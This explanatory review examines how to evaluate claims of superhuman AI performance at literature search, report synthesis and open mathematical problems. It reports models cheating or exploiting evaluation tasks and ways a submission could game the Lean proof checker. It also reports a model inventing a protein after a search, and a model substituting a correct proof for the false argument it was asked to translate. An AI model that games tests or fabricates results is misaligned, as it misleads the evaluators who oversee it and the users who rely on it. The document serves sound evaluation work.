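The same attempts therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the first rule puts the horizon below the length of these tasks and the other two put it above.

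Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a weakness. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, which is sometimes false. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to pass the test by any means.

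METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the general trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Counting exploited runs as failures is the safest of the three rules for a claim about superhuman reasoning, because an exploit then never counts as evidence of reasoning. Repairing the faulty tasks and running them again, as Anthropic did with its 11 questions, would be better still.

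Scoring rules can also deny an agent credit for correct answers. Pagadala and colleagues used a program that accepted answers only in an exact format and rejected 23 of Nemotron's because they were in bold type. Allowing bold type raised Nemotron's count of correct answers in one test condition from 21 to 25.

### The checks in order

Evaluators should start with checks that need few resources or could invalidate later results, and leave the more demanding ones until they know the score is worth explaining.

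1. **Choose the scoring rule before the first run.** Decide how many attempts to allow, whether to report avg@k or pass@k, how to count refusals, and what to do with attempts that involve leaks or exploits. Choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick the rule with the most impressive result.
2. **Run the closed-book test.** Use the exact model under evaluation and the same number of attempts as in the main test, with the same instruction about guessing. Later, report the agent's search score separately for questions that it could and couldn't answer without tools.
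3. **Close known leaks.** Search for distinctive sentences from the questions, then block the sites that contain them in both searches and page visits.
4. **Run the agent and inspect the trajectories.** Let a second model flag possible leaks and exploits, and have people confirm them. People should also read a random sample of trajectories that the model didn't flag, since automatic detectors miss some cases.
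5. **Repeat the affected questions.** Remove the leak or repair the fault first. Report the new score alongside the stricter one that counts every confirmed case as a failure.
6. **Find out where the answers came from.** Check whether each correct answer first appeared in the agent's reasoning or in a search result. If the test uses a fixed collection of documents, remove the supporting evidence and see whether the agent keeps its answer, changes it or declines to give one.
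7. **Write new questions and test people on them.** Include older facts from the same sources for comparison, and recruit people who had no part in writing or selecting the questions. If the agent still beats them on the new facts, with a closed-book score near zero, its lead can't come from remembering the answers.

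## Judging superhuman synthesis

A report on a migraine drug could describe and cite ten trials accurately but leave out an eleventh, larger trial that found no effect. A reader who checked every sentence against its source could still misjudge how well the drug works.

Synthesis is harder to score than search. The answer to a search question is short, so a marker can compare it with a reference answer. A report makes dozens of claims, some much more important than others, and two good reports on the same topic may have hardly a sentence in common. Omissions are the hardest errors to score, because only someone who already knows the literature will notice what is missing.

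### PaperQA2 against biologists

The first prominent claim of superhuman synthesis came in September 2024 from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) ran three tests of PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers. The agent searches for papers and cuts them into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance, and the agent writes its answer from the best summaries. It can search again or follow a paper's citations, but in its most accurate runs it averaged only 1.26 searches per question.

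The first test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science answered some of the questions. They had up to a week for each set of questions and could use their institutions' journal access and any online tools except AI. The first three rows below are rough calculations from the published averages.

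| Result per 100 questions | PaperQA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined to answer | 22 | 8 |
| Precision (share of answers given that were right) | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The claim of superhuman performance applies only to precision, since people got about as many questions right. The pay scheme may explain part of the gap in precision. People earned a bonus for each right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so it made sense to guess. If they had declined the 14 questions they were least sure of, and this had removed four right answers and ten wrong ones, their precision would have been 64 out of 78, or 82%.

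The researchers wrote 101 of the questions after they had finished most of their work on the agent. They report about the same accuracy on these as on the earlier ones, which suggests they hadn't tuned the agent too closely to the test. But precision was about ten points lower on the new questions with each of the three language models they compared. With GPT-4-Turbo, it fell from 91.3% to 81.8%.

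LitQA2 is also mainly a test of search. Skarlinski and colleagues note that answering a question often requires only one passage from one paper, so even a clear win would be weak evidence about synthesis.

Leaked answers can raise people's scores too. In a later round, several people scored above 90% on question sets where the average score had been 66.3%. Websites had copied the published questions, so a simple Google search now found them. The researchers excluded the affected answers.

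### Gene articles and contradictions

For the second test, PaperQA2 wrote articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Four experts graded 375 statements from the two sets of articles without knowing which set each came from.

| | PaperQA2's articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,219 words | 890 words |
| Cited, and the source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
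| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited, but the source doesn't support the statement | 13.5% | 24.9% |

Much of this lead comes from citation. Graders were instructed to judge whether the cited source supported a statement, not whether the statement was true. A true statement counted against an article if it had no citation or linked to a database the reader would have to search.

The better evidence concerns errors of reasoning, where a statement contradicts its sources or goes beyond them. The researchers sorted the unsupported statements themselves and found 12 such errors among 171 statements by PaperQA2 and 26 among 169 from Wikipedia. This supports the claim that PaperQA2 writes more reliable gene articles than Wikipedia's volunteers had, but not that it would beat a geneticist with a week to write one. The graders saw only what the articles included, so the test didn't measure whether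 either set left out something important.

In the third test, the system looked for contradictions between papers. It extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers, searched the literature for evidence against each claim, and flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who read its reasoning and evidence agreed with 70% of a sample of the flagged contradictions. The paper concludes that biology papers contain, on average, at least 1.64 contradictions that experts would confirm.

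That minimum is doubtful, because reading the system's argument may have swayed the experts. In a stricter version of the test, experts saw the same passages without the reasoning. They agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims but with the system on only 60.4%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Nobody measured how many contradictions people would find by themselves. Checking over 3,000 claims against the literature is more than most researchers would attempt, so the test shows wide coverage. If anything, the evidence suggests that the system does not judge contradictions better than people do.

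### Questions that need several sources

A question can have a short answer that depends on several sources. This keeps marking easy while requiring some synthesis. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SciExplore*, wrote 103 tasks of this general kind:

- 39 ask for a fact that takes several steps through scientific databases to find.
- 32 ask for a paper from a vague description.
- 14 ask for the references missing from a paragraph.
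- 18 ask for a table comparing findings from many papers.

No agent did well on all four. Tongyi DeepResearch was best on the database tasks, with 43.6%, and OpenAI's Deep Research was best on the tables, with 30.1% of cells and 18.6% of whole rows correct. The paper gives Deep Research the highest overall score, 49.4%, but applying its stated weights to the four task scores gives 40.4%.

Search sometimes made answers worse. One question required identifying the protein with 604 amino acids that a sore-throat drug acts on, given the drug's uses and chemical formula. A model answered correctly without search, but with search it chose a sodium channel known for its role in pain. After reading that this protein has about 1,956 amino acids, the model made up a 604-amino-acid version of it.

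Tang and colleagues nonetheless found that systems that searched more were generally more accurate, and concluded that search effort is crucial. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' study, the less accurate agents took more search turns. Both findings could be right, since GPT-5.1 made fewer than two searches per question on SciExplore, which is probably too few. But Tang and colleagues compare different systems, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of searching the way raising SMTL's step limit did.

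The study found that the number of retrieval steps a database task requires doesn't predict how hard the task is for agents. The task counts and averages below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Steps | Tasks | People | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenAI Deep Research | Average of six systems with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 67% | 44% | 22% | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
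| 4 | 8 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 38% | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 21% |

People's scores fall steadily, while each agent's scores go up and down. Tang and colleagues explain that people narrow the search one step at a time, whereas agents can skip steps because they often guess an answer and then verify it. *LiveBrowseComp* also argued that agents often search this way.

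That is plausible, but the groups are so small that one task changes a score by 10 to 25 points. When the groups are combined, the six systems' average falls from 32% on tasks with two or three steps to 19% on longer ones, while people's falls from 63% to 40%. These drops are proportionally almost the same, so the number of steps may well matter for agents too.

Questions like these can show that an agent combined the facts it needed, but not whether it could choose which facts belong in a report, because the question already determines which facts are needed.

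### Checking each claim against its source

Claim-by-claim checking, the method used to grade the gene articles, works on a report of any length. It catches invented facts and citations that don't support the text, but it would give the migraine report full marks. It also rewards caution, since a report can score 100% by making only a few obvious statements.

An agent can cite the right paper and still report the wrong figure. One SciExplore task required a table of brain-stimulation studies, including the number of participants in each. For one study, an agent entered 20, the number in the abstract, but only 18 people finished the experiment, a detail given later in the paper. A checker who read only the abstract would have accepted the agent's figure.

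### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of things a good report should contain and mistakes it should avoid, so it can penalise omissions. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, with weights from −5 to 5. A language model judges whether a report meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The score is

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

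where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and mᵢ is 1, 0.5 or 0. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and a serious error with weight −4. A report that meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third scores (5 + 1.5)/10, or 65%. If it also makes the error, it scores 25%.

Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. In about half of all failures, the system missed an unstated expectation or didn't connect information across sources. An unstated expectation might be that an explanation of a medical treatment will mention its side effects.

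These scores can't support or refute a claim of superhuman synthesis, because the study scored no reports by people. An expert given a day might score 90% or 50%. An agent also gets credit only for what the rubric's writers thought of, so it gains nothing by finding an important study they missed. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with but didn't necessarily specialize in.

The judging adds more uncertainty. When the model judges could mark each criterion only as met or not met, their agreement with experts was 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by three or four points. Having a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail lowered it by about 20 points, which is a reason to be cautious about generating rubrics automatically.

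Criteria can also come from experts' surveys of a field. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which takes many of its criteria from published survey papers and covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields. This approach scales well, but it treats the surveys as complete, so a system that improved on them would get no credit for the improvement.

Newer results suggest that there is still much room for improvement, and that the software around a model affects its performance. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores how much of the expected content a report covers. On 24 sampled cases, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 52.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash covered more than that when it ran in an open research program from LangChain, where it scored 11.7 points higher than in the benchmark's own software.

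### Blind preference

Experts can also read two reports without knowing who wrote them and choose the better one. This lets them judge qualities that checklists handle badly, such as whether a report emphasises the right things. If one report is by a person and the other by an agent, this method also compares people with agents directly.

The main weakness is that an expert can't check a hundred citations in half an hour, so a fluent report with hidden errors may win. Judging is even harder when the system knows more than the expert. Length may also sway readers. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28, even though the judge was checking specific criteria. The longer reports may have scored higher because they contained more substance, and asking for an overall preference would make it even harder to separate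 the effect of substance from that of length.

It is also difficult to hide who wrote a whole report. To hide who wrote single statements, Skarlinski and colleagues put them into the same format and replaced their references with random numbers. Judges could probably still tell who wrote a 10,000-word report with 100 citations, even after the same changes.

Comparing two reports does help experts find some omissions. If only one report mentions the eleventh migraine trial, the expert learns that the other left it out. Evaluators could make better use of this by giving experts a list of the sources that appear in only one report and enough time to read them.

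### Complete lists

Some research tasks ask for every item that meets certain conditions, so omissions are easy to count. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, collected 900 questions, most of which seem to be of this kind. The main measures are precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent lists. The F1 score combines them:

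F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Gemini Deep Research had an average F1 of 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers were exactly right. Another 10.3% included every correct item but also some wrong ones. Part of the task is knowing when to stop searching, since an agent can't easily tell whether there are no more items or it just hasn't found them yet.

For one question, GPT-5 Pro had to identify the botanists with papers in a certain section of an Oxford library who never held a particular professorship. It found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held the post, so its answer was wrong despite perfect recall.

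Three reviewers independently researched each DeepSearchQA question to check the answers. Their research could have produced a human score, but the results table lists only AI systems.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested people. Its 200 tasks ask for large tables, such as every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The benchmark reports F1 for single cells and for whole rows, as well as a success rate (*WideSeek-R1*, 2026). An attempt succeeds only if the whole table is right.

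| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best AI system | 5.1% |
| One person working alone | 20% |
| Several people checking each other's work | nearly 100% |

The success rate is strict because one wrong row fails the whole table. An agent that gets each of the concert table's 533 rows right 99% of the time, independently, has a 0.5% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9% per row, the chance is 59%. With enough retries, agents reached a cell-level F1 of nearly 80%, so they could find most of the facts.

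The choice of tasks also favoured people, since Wong and colleagues discarded any question that a model could answer from memory. People compiled the reference tables too, which may partly explain why groups of people matched them so well. The test dates from August 2025, and current agents may do much better. Still, a single person did about four times as well in the test as the best commercial system, although the paper describes such systems as "often superhuman" at synthesising information.

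Complete lists say little about the rest of synthesis. An agent could list all eleven migraine trials and still misjudge what they show together.

### When the measure decides the winner

Suppose a treatment has been tested in 40 trials, and a team of experts and an agent each try to list them all. The experts list 25 trials, of which 24 are correct, and the agent lists 45, of which 34 are correct.

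One way to compare them is to give a point for each correct entry and subtract c points for each wrong one:

value = correct entries − c × wrong entries.

| Measure | Experts | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96% | 76% | experts |
| Recall | 60% | 85% | agent |
| F1 | 74% | 80% | agent |
| Value if c = 0.5 | 23.5 | 28.5 | agent |
| Value if c = 2 | 22 | 12 | experts |

The agent beat the experts on recall and F1 but made eleven times as many errors. The two lists have equal value when c = 1. A researcher who plans to read every trial loses only a few minutes per wrong entry, so the agent's list is better for them. A doctor who will act on the list without checking it should probably prefer the experts' list. SciExplore scores its tables by recall alone, so wrong extra rows don't lower an agent's score.

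The answer key could also be incomplete. If six of the agent's 11 "wrong" entries are real trials that the key missed, the agent's precision rises to 89% and the experts' recall falls to 52%. Evaluators should check such entries before counting them as errors, as they should with rival answers to search questions.

The agent's higher recall may come partly from listing more entries. To test this, evaluators can ask it to rank its entries by confidence and compare its first 25 with the experts' 25. If at least 24 are correct, the agent is at least as precise as the experts at the same length, and any correct entries further down its list are extra. If only 19 are correct, the experts are more precise at that length, and the agent finds more trials only by including more mistakes.

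## Measuring when no person has the answer

People who write search questions can start from a known fact and work backwards to the question, but nobody can do that for an open mathematical problem. A claim of superhuman reasoning would mean most on problems like these, so evaluators need a substitute for an answer key. The table lists five, roughly in order of how much they prove.

| Substitute | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
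|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | the formal statement is true | the statement may not say what people meant |
| Automatic score above the best known result | the new result beats the record | the record may be weak, or the scoring program faulty |
| Comparison with hidden recent work | the system didn't copy a published solution | graders may miss errors, and at least one person already had a solution |
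| Consistency checks | the answers don't contradict each other | all of them may be false |
| Assisted human judgement | a judge with help accepted the answer | the judge may have accepted a bad argument |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, earlier results and a few axioms. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof and doesn't require anyone to understand the argument, so people can confirm a proof that none of them could have found.

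A submission could pass dishonestly by assuming the result as an axiom, redefining a word in the statement or switching off part of the checking. Lean's developers built a program, Comparator, to block these tricks. It requires the submission to prove exactly the original statement, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs but predicts that false acceptances will be exceedingly rare.

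The more serious risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its writer intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include −2. Someone might formalise the rule that (a − b) + b = a without noticing this. A model could then disprove it with a = 3 and b = 5, since 0 + 5 is 5, not 3. The disproof would be valid in Lean but wouldn't refute the rule the writer had in mind.

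Ambiguous wording causes the same trouble with real problems. In an earlier project, an agent resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven open problems, but this unambiguously settled only four of the problems. One of the others used "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

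### Sixty-eight open problems

The best controlled test of this kind uses questions posed or studied by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, selected 68 conjectures for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

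GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including less systematic ones with larger budgets, Astra resolved five. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
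| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

The repeated attempts suggest that Astra didn't need brute force to solve at least two of the problems, even though going from two solutions to five took eleven times the spending. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 repeated attempts, or 7.3%, but it solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts. If its chance of success were 7.3% on every problem, the odds of that would be about one in seven million. Astra could reliably solve problems 74 and 126, and extra attempts made no difference to whether it solved them.

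Problems 548 and 571 are closer to what repeated sampling would produce, since two of the three attempts at each failed. But three attempts are far too few to count as trying very many options. More attempts of the same kind would probably have helped little on the 56 problems that Astra never solved. If the 172 failures were independent, the average chance of success per attempt was below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

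An accounting error makes the case against brute force slightly stronger. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered it at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it was over budget. Counting that disproof, the run solved three problems for about $37,000, while all the other attempts cost roughly $180,000 and solved two more.

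The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, or 2% of the total. A buyer who doesn't know in advance which problems will be solved has to pay for the failed attempts too, which brings the cost to $44,000 per problem solved.

These figures cover repeated attempts, but not the search within each one. Each success took between 5 and 84 hours of work, and Astra could run code and test proofs throughout, so it may have tried many ideas. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Astra is therefore unlikely to have relied on a single lucky path, though a problem that can be solved with three different arguments may also have been easier than people thought.

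Nobody knows how much time mathematicians had spent on these problems, so the human baseline consists of censored attempts of unknown length. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and most of the others have received a lot of attention in recent decades. That history is much better evidence of difficulty than a two-hour trial with paid annotators, but it doesn't show that people couldn't have solved the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

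Requiring proofs in Lean probably understates what models can do. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find such a proof but use up its budget while formalising it.

The formal statements also need checking. Epoch AI took 50 of them from a Google DeepMind collection and had AI write the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, and at the September launch Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to review them.

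The web page for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of several hundred manuscripts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

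Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate is probably higher, since most of the papers have probably had few readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs as of late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

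Press reports disagree about whether experts have endorsed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed them, which fits better with the withdrawals a day later.

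To test for brute force, evaluators also need data on the failures. OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. If every failure also took three hours, the model ran for about 32 hours per group. Both figures are rough because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and failed attempts often take longer than successful ones.

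Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed. If so, the 9% isn't a success rate on problems that people had chosen and found hard.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would be good evidence that the papers didn't come from repeated sampling, but OpenAI hasn't released the prompts, the model or the computing time for each problem. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can replicate the results.

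As with its earlier results, outsiders can check some of OpenAI's later results more fully than others. On 26 October, it announced solutions to three more famous problems and published the model's output for two of them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it. Until that proof is public, the announcement of the third solution is only weak evidence of what the model can do.

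### When the proof and the paper differ

Even a correct Lean proof doesn't show that the paper published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a short example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly never negative in this range.

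Astra was supposed to translate the false argument into Lean. It wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof would conclude that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's best-known mathematical result. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. At one step, the 166-page paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof use different bounds and reach them by different arguments.

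The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough evidence of ability, provided its final statement is the right one. People who want to learn from the result need the paper, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

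Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. So no program can faithfully translate every possible text, but a mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as the team did.

A formal proof can't show where the ideas came from. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. An open problem has no published solution to memorise, but a model may still have seen most of the steps.

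### Beating the best known result

In many problems, such as packing circles into a square, the goal is to find the best possible construction rather than a proof. A program can score each attempt, and the evaluator compares that score with the best on record.

A new record is more impressive the harder people had tried to beat the old one. AlphaEvolve set a record on an inequality problem, but when Gideoni and colleagues broadened the problem, even simple sampling did better than that record, which was evidently some way from the best possible result.

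Scoring programs can also accept things they shouldn't. Some benchmarks ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only to many decimal places, and accept any formula that matches. If a system tries N unrelated formulas and the check covers d digits, the expected number of false matches is roughly

N × 10^(−d).

Checking a million formulas to six digits would produce about one false match, while checking them to 20 digits would make a false match extremely unlikely. So a system that searches by brute force needs a stricter check than one that proposes a single formula. Even then, a match supports the formula but doesn't prove it.

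Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on unsolved problems describes a set of problems, each with its own purpose-built checking program. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might not recognise correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so it's impossible to tell from a low score how many of the failures are due to the system. Only OpenAI has bought access to the checkers so far. A developer with that access can run a model until an answer passes, so any announced solution should come with the number of attempts.

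### Twelve hours with a hidden judge

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests what agents achieve when given much longer to improve their scores. It has 134 tasks in areas such as scientific modelling, software, optimisation and formal mathematics, and each can keep an agent working for at least 12 hours. The recorded estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours per task.

The agent works in an isolated environment where it can run its own tests. A separate environment scores each submission on hidden cases and returns limited feedback. The system also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals without telling it the result. The hidden cases make it harder to score well by tuning a solution to the visible tests, but repeated submissions still reveal some information about the hidden cases. If an agent sets a record after fifty submissions, evaluators should therefore do a final check on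 fresh cases.

*EdgeBench* reports that average scores over time closely follow the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent scores 51 points after 12 hours, 55 after 24 and 58 after 72. If the best known result is worth 65 points, the curve predicts that the agent will never reach it.

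The curve isn't reliable enough to distinguish a slow agent from one that has hit its limit. It describes averages over many tasks, while progress on a single task may stall for hours and then jump. Several other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390 for this one, and they may imply different ceilings.

*EdgeBench* also found that agents did better when they worked continuously than when they restarted independently. This is evidence against pure brute force, because the agents gained something from their earlier failures. It doesn't show that they are superhuman, since the 57.2 hours are an estimate of effort, not an expert's score.

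### A yardstick without people

Hector Zenil and colleagues tried to do without both human scores and human records in *SuperARC* (2025). Their test gives a system a sequence and asks for a rule that generates it. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a program that prints the squares is a better answer than one that simply stores the five numbers, and the difference grows as the sequence gets longer. The theory behind this is Kolmogorov complexity:

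K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

On this view, a system that finds shorter programs has understood more of the structure. The scale is not tied to human performance, so it could in principle rank systems that far outperform any person. The paper reports that leading language models did poorly and that a method based on the researchers' own theory did best.

The usual objections to using complexity as a measure apply here. No program can calculate K(x) for every sequence, so practical tests must approximate it. The value also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a very long sequence but can exceed the differences between short ones. It is also unsurprising that a method built on this theory wins a test scored by the same theory. Most importantly, someone would have to show that compressing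 sequences predicts success at other tasks, such as finding a proof or an obscure document. Showing this would require a test with known answers, which the complexity measure was meant to avoid.

### Problems solved but not published

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors had solved in their own work but never posted proofs for. A model can't have memorised the solutions, and everyone knows that each problem is solvable.

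In the first round in February 2026, entrants had a week to run their models on ten problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. OpenAI tried all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had been confident about another attempt, but experts judged it to be wrong.

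The rules of that round allowed for human help. OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and passed work between it and ChatGPT for checking. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that they hadn't expected AI companies to put so much labour into the round. A success could therefore reflect the team's work as well as the model's ability.

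The organisers ran four AI systems themselves for the second round, in June. Thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them, with two or three reading each one. They could ask for minor or major revisions, as journal referees do, and they considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

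The score of seven in ten combines the results of four systems. A problem counted if any system's answer passed, so each system may have passed fewer than seven. The organisers also needed problems with fairly short proofs for practical reasons, which may have made the problems easier than typical research.

This method is good at ruling out memorized answers, but it can't establish that a system can do what no person can, because at least one person had already solved each problem. It could support a claim about speed, or about being better than most specialists, but only if evaluators gave the same problems to other mathematicians in the same field, with the same one-week limit.

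### Catching contradictions

Evaluators can find some errors without knowing any answers by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea and applies it to a chess program stronger than any human player, forecasts by GPT-4 and AI decisions about bail. The chess program sometimes gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

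GPT-4 also made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. Suppose a model predicts that the world record for the 100 metres will be 9.50 seconds in 2030 and 9.56 seconds in 2035. A record can't get slower, and the second forecast is 0.06 seconds slower than the first, so at least one must be off by 0.03 seconds or more. The evaluator can establish this years before the actual records are known.

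The model would have passed the check if it had predicted 9.50 seconds and then 4.00 seconds, even though that forecast is absurd. The check can prove that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can pass it with answers that are all false.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the accuracy of a search agent. An evaluator can ask each question twice, with the clues in a different order. If the question has one right answer and the agent gives two different ones, at most one is correct. When the agent disagrees with itself on a share d of the questions, its average accuracy is at most

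1 − d/2.

If an agent answers each question twice and its answers conflict on 30% of the questions, it is right at most 85% of the time. An agent whose answers always agree could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark, tests whether models notice contradictions in a question. It includes 99 flawed problems, where a good mathematician would object instead of answering, and no model scored above 50% on them. A model's confident solution to an open problem may therefore be no evidence that the problem makes sense. Scores on flawed problems need to be reported beside scores on sound ones, since a system that objected to everything would get full marks on these 99.

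### Judges who know less than the system

When none of these methods applies, people have to judge the answer, often with help from other models. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need such help once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. To test whether the help works, researchers choose questions with known answers, give the system an advantage over the judge, and measure how often the judge reaches the right answer with and without help.

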